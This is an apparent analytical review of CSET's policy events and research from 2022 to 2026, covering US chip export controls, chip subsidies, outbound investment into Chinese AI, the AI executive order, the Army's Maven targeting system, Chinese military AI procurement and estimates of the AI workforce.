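Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had said the previous weekend that the bureau was dramatically underfunded, according to The Washington Times (2023). Three senior House Republicans wanted reform before more funding, arguing that revoking licences to sell to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, took "political will" and not money. They had a point about licences, but the bureau needs staff to catch smugglers.

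Estevez had already explained the 2022 rules at length at CNAS, three weeks after their release, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The CSET conversation is useful because in it he gave a standard that others can use to judge the policy.

### Have the controls caused delay and raised costs?

BIS may not know. Wolf told the US-China commission in 2024 that the bureau lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

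The evidence of higher costs is fairly good. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that Chinese companies had to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, run them with worse software and use more electricity. He said that China had not reached parity in advanced chips and was further behind in the equipment to make them. He also said that the Chinese themselves regarded access to computing power as their biggest shortfall. Estevez ran the policy and has reason to defend it, but if the equipment controls were working, one would also expect a shortage of good chips.

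Delay is harder to judge. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced a processor for a Huawei phone despite the restrictions. The chip was in the 7-nanometre class, which few companies had been able to make. Estevez said that SMIC's process was "low-yield", meaning many of the chips came out faulty, and that the company had "potentially" broken US law, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC potentially broke US law*.

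China's AI models are stronger evidence against the controls. The Wire China's interviewer told Estevez that Chinese companies were by some measures level with American ones. He answered that his team had never expected a huge gap but had wanted to keep the gap as large as possible. In April 2026 Huawei announced that its chips could run the latest model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Some reports suggested that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips for training, the stage that needs the most computing power. If so, the model is evidence that the controls did not fully work and that China still needed American hardware.

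Chinese users still got access to restricted chips in at least two ways, through smuggling and remote rental. Reporters identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police all the goods it controls. Estevez doubted that smuggling could supply enough chips to matter. He worried more about Chinese companies renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was legal.

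American policy also changed, which makes the record harder to interpret. In December 2024 the Biden administration added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers and extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips (Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, 2025). The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that Estevez called "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". He warned in January 2026 that such sales would narrow China's gap in AI, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). Any Chinese progress that depends on H200s is a result of loosening the controls, so it is weak evidence of whether the original ones worked.

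In November 2026 Washington tightened chip export controls again. BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) that the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad. That week Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

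Chinese analysts predicted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that American pressure would speed up the switch to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper, but many in the American chip industry make a similar argument. Estevez answers that China announced its plan for self-sufficiency in 2015, long before the chip rules. China therefore already wanted its own chips, but the controls could still have changed how quickly it switched to them.

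The evidence that the controls raised China's costs is stronger than the evidence that they delayed China for long. However, most of this evidence concerns commercial chips and models, while Estevez said the controls were meant to slow the Chinese military.

### Subsidies for American chip factories

In 2022 Will Hunt of CSET and John VerWey held an event on how to attract the most advanced chip manufacturing to the United States. CSET says they discussed financial incentives, training and regulation. Money alone would not be enough, according to Hunt's research. New American factories could create up to 27,000 jobs, and he estimated that at least 3,500 of the workers would have to come from abroad, mostly engineers from Taiwan and China. VerWey had argued in a CSET paper, *No Permits, No Fabs*, that the government should speed up permits for building factories.

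President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act that August. VerWey returned on 30 March 2023 for "Betting the House", which covered how to spend the act's funding to make the whole supply chain more secure. A country with new factories can still depend on others for earlier and later steps in production. VerWey had already recommended targeted incentives for advanced packaging, the stage at which manufacturers connect and enclose finished chips. If the United States makes chips but sends them to Asia for packaging, a crisis there could cut off its supply.

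In its fifth-anniversary review, CSET wrote that its early work on semiconductor supply chains "laid part of the groundwork" for the law, and linked to Khan's January 2021 paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, as support. Congress had been considering chip subsidies for months before the paper came out. Khan had pointed to a Senate bill with federal support and tax credits when he spoke to the Commerce committee in July 2020.

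CSET therefore did not originate the subsidies, and it claims credit only for "part of the groundwork." Its researchers may have helped shape details or persuade particular offices during the two years before the bill passed. Showing that would require evidence such as a provision that follows a CSET recommendation or a staff member who remembers using the research. "Betting the House" came too late to influence the law and could only have affected how the Commerce Department spent the money. CSET had some access to the department, since Weinstein moderated a public discussion with Raimondo about the law in February 2023.

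### American investment in Chinese AI

The event "Turn off the Tap?", on 16 February 2023, covered American investment in China. The US government had long reviewed foreign investments in American companies for security risks, but it had no similar system for this outbound investment. Weinstein and Ngor Luong presented their study *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, which measured the amount of this investment.

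CSET researchers found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in their data. The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion in total, but this includes money from investors of other nationalities, so the American share could have been much smaller. The number of deals is a safer guide to American involvement, though it gives small and large stakes equal weight.

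Investors provide more than money. In 2022 Weinstein told The Washington Post that executives of Sequoia Capital China, an affiliate of the Silicon Valley firm, sometimes sat on the boards of companies they invested in, and that their management experience and reputation were a "huge" help to a company trying to enter the world market. A rule based only on the size of an investment would not account for this help.

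In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, prohibit some deals and require investors to report others. Congress wrote outbound-investment screening into law in December 2025.

The restrictions had been proposed well before the CSET event, although they came after it. Lawmakers were exploring a screening system by June 2022, according to The Export Practitioner (2022). Raimondo and Estevez had both expressed support in May, and the White House backed a disclosure requirement that summer. Weinstein and Luong added a count of the deals while officials were deciding which ones to cover. Biden's order listed managerial help and access to talent among its reasons for restricting investment. Weinstein had given similar reasons in 2022, but by then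 she was one of many people in Washington arguing for controls.

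## 2024 to 2026: AI rules, military use, China's suppliers and the workforce

Many of CSET's events in 2022 and 2023 dealt with rules that the US government might adopt. In 2024 the centre also looked at how agencies were carrying out existing rules. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave agencies across the government tasks ranging from testing new AI systems to recruiting skilled staff. Three researchers reviewed the results on 31 January 2024 in CSET's online event *AI Executive Order Report Card*.

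### Checking on the executive order

Luke Koslosky, who worked on workforce policy, had followed 38 of the order's provisions and tasks. Agencies had finished 11, and 25 were in progress but not yet due. He could not judge the remaining two, on immigration, without talking to embassies abroad. As far as he could tell, nothing was late, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

This matches the White House's statement two days earlier, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that agencies had completed every 90-day action. In *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), Stanford HAI also described "swift progress", but urged agencies to keep up the pace for the next deadlines.

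Finishing a task did not necessarily make AI systems safer. Heather Frase, who worked on AI testing, pointed out that many of the directives only told agencies to make plans or write guidance. Agencies would still have to put safety measures into practice, and "the big thing" they needed for that was funding. Jack Corrigan thought the provisions on critical infrastructure were more concrete. They set a timeline for regulators to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, and a process for turning safety guidelines into binding rules where necessary.

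Koslosky mainly complained that the order did not properly define AI talent. It mentioned "AI-enabling talent", meaning people in non-technical jobs who support AI work, but agencies had different lists of which jobs and skills counted. CSET later had to solve a similar problem in its own workforce data.

Two more events that spring followed the order. Iranga Kahangama, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, discussed his department's AI work on 29 April, and a panel on 6 June considered what policymakers should do next about AI in biology. On 14 November CSET reviewed the year's developments in AI governance worldwide.

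President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration also withdrew the companion memo on how agencies should use AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Frase had named funding as the order's main gap, but the next president's power to revoke it turned out to matter more.

CSET's next few events depended less on one president's policy. Around the turn of the year it introduced AGORA, a tool for examining laws, regulations and standards on AI, at a session that also included forecasts for 2025. On 24 February it joined two other Georgetown centres to discuss how the federal government buys and uses AI. On 25 March, according to CSET's listing, speakers discussed how red-teaming works in practice and how to make it more useful. Agencies still had to buy and test AI systems after the order was gone, so these subjects stayed relevant longer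 than a count of completed tasks.

From April 2025, CSET's public events shifted to competition with China and then to the workforce. The first Spring Symposium, held that month, was titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Alan Estevez, who had by then left government, gave the keynote and joined CSET's new advisory board in October. The change of subject fits the new administration's priorities, but CSET held only five public events that year, too few to show that the change was deliberate.

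On 10 April 2024, months before the presidential election, the CSET researcher Josh Goldstein and outside experts discussed how the media, AI providers and social media companies could help people find reliable information and recognise AI-made content. The earlier GPT-3 webinar had also dealt with disinformation written by machines.

### How an Army corps adopted Maven

CSET's largest military event of these years was *Building the Tech Coalition*, a half-day conference on 29 August 2024. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, gave the keynote. The conference presented a paper of the same name about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The corps had adopted the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018.

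The system combines data from military and commercial satellites and other sensors. Computer-vision algorithms highlight images that may show a target, and an intelligence analyst reviews them. Officers then decide which targets are lawful and important enough to strike. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval, then to a unit that can fire. Analysts later use it to record the damage. Soldiers without the system did most of this by hand.

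Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, traced how the corps got there. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and quoted them anonymously. The team also watched one exercise and used press reports and contract announcements. They wanted to collect lessons for other military units, so they did not measure the system's accuracy.

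The project began in 2017, when a memo from Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put Marine colonel Drew Cukor in charge of bringing AI into military operations. The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to work with him. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with combat, and he found willing partners in General Erik Kurilla, who led the corps, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently soldiers could find and strike targets rather than by a fixed list of software milestones, so the developers could change direction.

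They worked in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals, companies wrote or changed software, and soldiers tried it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which went from simulations to live fire at practice targets. When soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it. Sometimes two companies competed on the same task. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought in new companies and dropped others, and at least 21 took part. Another company tested continuously, much as the Defense Science Board was urging the whole Pentagon to do that year.

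According to Probasco, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the support of more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history. Army leaders hoped eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike a target.

Even if that ratio is only roughly right, the saving would be large, but the comparison is hard to check. Probasco cites no source for it and does not define performance. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was in an exercise, where mistakes would not kill anyone. The two headcounts may also cover different work, since one includes everyone who supported the cell and the other counts only cell members.

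Soldiers also doubted AI for artillery at first. One summed up the early view as "This s--- don't work". Many changed their minds after using it, though operators still switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Moving the project from intelligence to artillery also diverted money from the intelligence agencies' plans. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss, which many start-ups could not afford to do.

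The corps was both a partner in the research project and its subject. Work and O'Callaghan spoke at the conference, along with executives from the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril and the head of the agency that now runs Project Maven. These speakers knew well how the Pentagon had managed to adopt the software, but the programme included no prominent critic of AI targeting.

In 2024 the Maven system still lacked guaranteed long-term funding. By April 2026 the Pentagon had made it a formal programme of record, with a regular place in its budget. Probasco discussed the decision in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), an article listed as CSET's. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson said that every US combatant command was using the system and that it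 supported American operations against Iran.

The military used AI in that war to process intelligence and identify targets, according to CSET's summary of a USA Today article that included Probasco's views. Commanders were evidently willing to rely on such software, but their willingness does not show how accurate it was.

Manson told The Wire China that when she began her research, the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a worldwide ban on autonomous lethal weapons, while the US military argued that AI and autonomy would deter enemies and save lives. Neither side could point to public examples of how an algorithm had performed in war. Without such evidence, outsiders cannot tell how often the software identifies the wrong target or how often a person catches the mistake. CSET's paper did not try to answer those questions.

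### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

On 7 October 2025 CSET held *China's AI Leap*, a conference in Washington on China's military modernisation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the keynote. CSET based the event partly on a study of Chinese military contracts, and The Wall Street Journal had covered the study as an exclusive. The study is the best written evidence of what CSET contributed to the event, but it is not evidence of what Moolenaar thought of it.

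In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used the same kind of records that CSET had used in *Harnessed Lightning* four years earlier. They searched for keywords in contract award notices the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then used language models to pick out those related to AI and extract the winners, bidders and prices, checking some of the results by hand. They ended up with 2,857 notices, compared with 343 contracts in the earlier study. The AI category is broad and includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language and vision models.

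At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where they could. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that do not report any state ownership, which the researchers called nontraditional vendors. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

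Defense One (2025) described one such company, JOUAV, which sells vertical-takeoff drones and software that combines data from heat sensors. A civilian crew on a fishing boat could use them to spot ships at night, well beyond the horizon.

The large state suppliers still matter most individually. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The roughly 250 newer vendors had 764 contracts between them, an average of only about three each. McFaul and colleagues concluded that the state companies still lead and that the newcomers "appear to be playing a substantial role".

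Public notices have clear limits as evidence:

- Classified purchases are missing, as in the earlier study. If the PLA gives its most sensitive work to state companies it trusts, the public records exaggerate the newcomers' importance.
- Only 2,090 of the notices included a price. These came to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.
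- A company that does not mention a state shareholder on its website counts as nontraditional. The researchers expected that many of these companies had informal or hidden ties to the state.
- Some notices from the first four months of 2023 were missing, which makes the trend uncertain. From May to December the number rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, or by about 20 percent (the study gives 16).

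The researchers wrote in the study that it was unclear whether Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion was responsible for the pattern they had found. McFaul and Bresnick went further in a Foreign Policy article published on the day of the conference, *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025). They wrote that their data "leaves little doubt" that military-civil fusion had become a reality, a line that CSET reprinted in its annual report. The data support the view that civilian companies sell AI to the PLA, but do not show that the policy caused those sales.

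The vast majority of the newer vendors and research institutions face no US sanctions, which is a practical problem for Washington. Blacklisting them all would be slow, and new companies could replace them. It could also cut off harmless research with Chinese universities, which the study favored protecting. Bresnick told The Wall Street Journal that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

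CSET says the study informed Congress's oversight of advanced chip exports to China. This claim is plausible given who gave the keynote, but CSET does not name a hearing, letter or bill that used the study.

A follow-up, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, looked at what the PLA was asking to buy. The requests included systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, tools to recover deleted data, and technology to make and detect deepfakes. The PLA described these sensitive capabilities in unusual detail, probably because it wanted offers from commercial companies that did not already know its needs.

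### Counting the AI workforce

CSET was studying AI workers long before its recent events on them. Diana Gehlhaus held panels on the subject in 2022, a year after she and Santiago Mutis published a study of how many AI workers the United States had. They counted everyone in an occupation as part of the AI workforce if people in that occupation commonly helped to develop AI.

CSET returned to the subject in 2025, when its workforce team started the CSET Salon, a series of smaller discussions on how the government could attract and keep technology staff. Major Katherine Carroll spoke at one of them in October about AI talent in the US Space Force.

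On 2 December CSET presented PATHWISE, an online tool that maps AI and cybersecurity workers and jobs across the United States, in a webinar called *The Talent Map*. The idea was that training programmes and hiring drives will fail if the workers are in one place and the jobs in another. PATHWISE combines job postings and online worker profiles from the data company Lightcast with government counts of graduates, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Track emerging technology talent*. After a demonstration, the CSET economist Matthias Oschinski led a discussion with two colleagues and two outside specialists, Tiffany Hsieh of the non-profit Jobs for the Future and Camille Dempsey, who runs an AI centre at PennWest University.

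CSET named community colleges first among PATHWISE's intended users, but the original version left out the two-year associate degrees that these colleges mainly award. CSET added them in June 2026, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*. PATHWISE still omits programmes that do not lead to a degree, so its coverage of short training courses is incomplete.

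#### Half a million workers or 28 million

The June update also changed whom the tool counts. Using its old list of occupations, CSET would have put the American AI workforce at nearly 28 million people, or roughly one worker in six, because that method included everyone in those occupations. CSET's new estimate, from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), is 519,000 and includes only people who directly help to build AI systems.

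In April CSET had explained why it wanted a narrower definition. Counting whole occupations includes many people who never work on AI and misses AI developers with unexpected job titles. Most other researchers look for AI skills in job postings, which keeps up better with new technology, but a single mention of an AI tool can cause an ordinary office job to be counted as an AI job. The new definition includes a project manager on a team building an AI model but excludes a database administrator who provides general support.

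To apply it, the researchers labelled about 1,000 job postings by hand and used them to help train a classifier, a program that sorts postings into AI development and everything else. It found 1.6 million AI development postings between January 2010 and February 2026, about 0.3 percent of the total. The researchers then estimated the number of workers in each occupation:

AI developers in an occupation = share of its postings that are for AI development × number of people employed in it

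For example, if 52 percent of postings for data scientists are for AI development, the method counts 52 percent of the country's data scientists. The total across all occupations is 519,000.

This method assumes that job postings reflect the jobs people already have, which nobody has tested directly for AI. Employers probably advertise more for fast-growing kinds of work, so the method may count too many people. The classifier also makes errors. It sorted 99 of 108 test postings correctly, but 45 of the 108 were AI development jobs, a far higher share than in the real data. If it wrongly selected just one in every 1,000 ordinary postings, mistakes would make up about 480,000 of the 1.6 million.

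The new figure is still much more useful than the old one for a government that wants to know how many people can build AI, but it would be the wrong figure for planning how to teach office workers to use AI or help people whose jobs AI might replace.

#### The 2026 symposium

Those wider questions were part of CSET's Spring Symposium, *Future-Ready* (2026), on 10 March 2026. CSET invited Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, to explain how she wanted to prepare American workers for an economy with more AI. Panels before and after her talk were to cover the current AI workforce and the policies it needed. CSET acknowledged worries about the future of work in its announcement but put more weight on "new, high-paying career fields".

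*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the panellists, shows who might not reach those careers. It counts 37.1 million American workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them were in jobs whose workers could, on average, adapt well to a move to other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had little capacity to adapt because of low savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local openings. Women made up 86 percent of this group.

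The NobleReach Foundation, a private non-profit, sponsored the symposium. It was also CSET's partner on PATHWISE, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *CSET, NobleReach Partner to Better Understand AI, Cyber Talent Demand & Supply*, so it supported both the research and the event that promoted the subject of that research. CSET thanked NobleReach on the event page but did not do the same for Open Philanthropy at the 2020 testing panel.

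On 25 March CSET hosted a talk on biotechnology with Jessica Dymond of IQT, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies. It was still the latest event in the centre's public listing in July. By October the workforce team's page had new reports but no event after the symposium. One report covers 550 people who received the Nobel Prize or one of three other science and technology awards between 2014 and 2024. According to CSET, immigrants make up nearly half of the US recipients of such awards, and most of those immigrants first came to the country as students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars.
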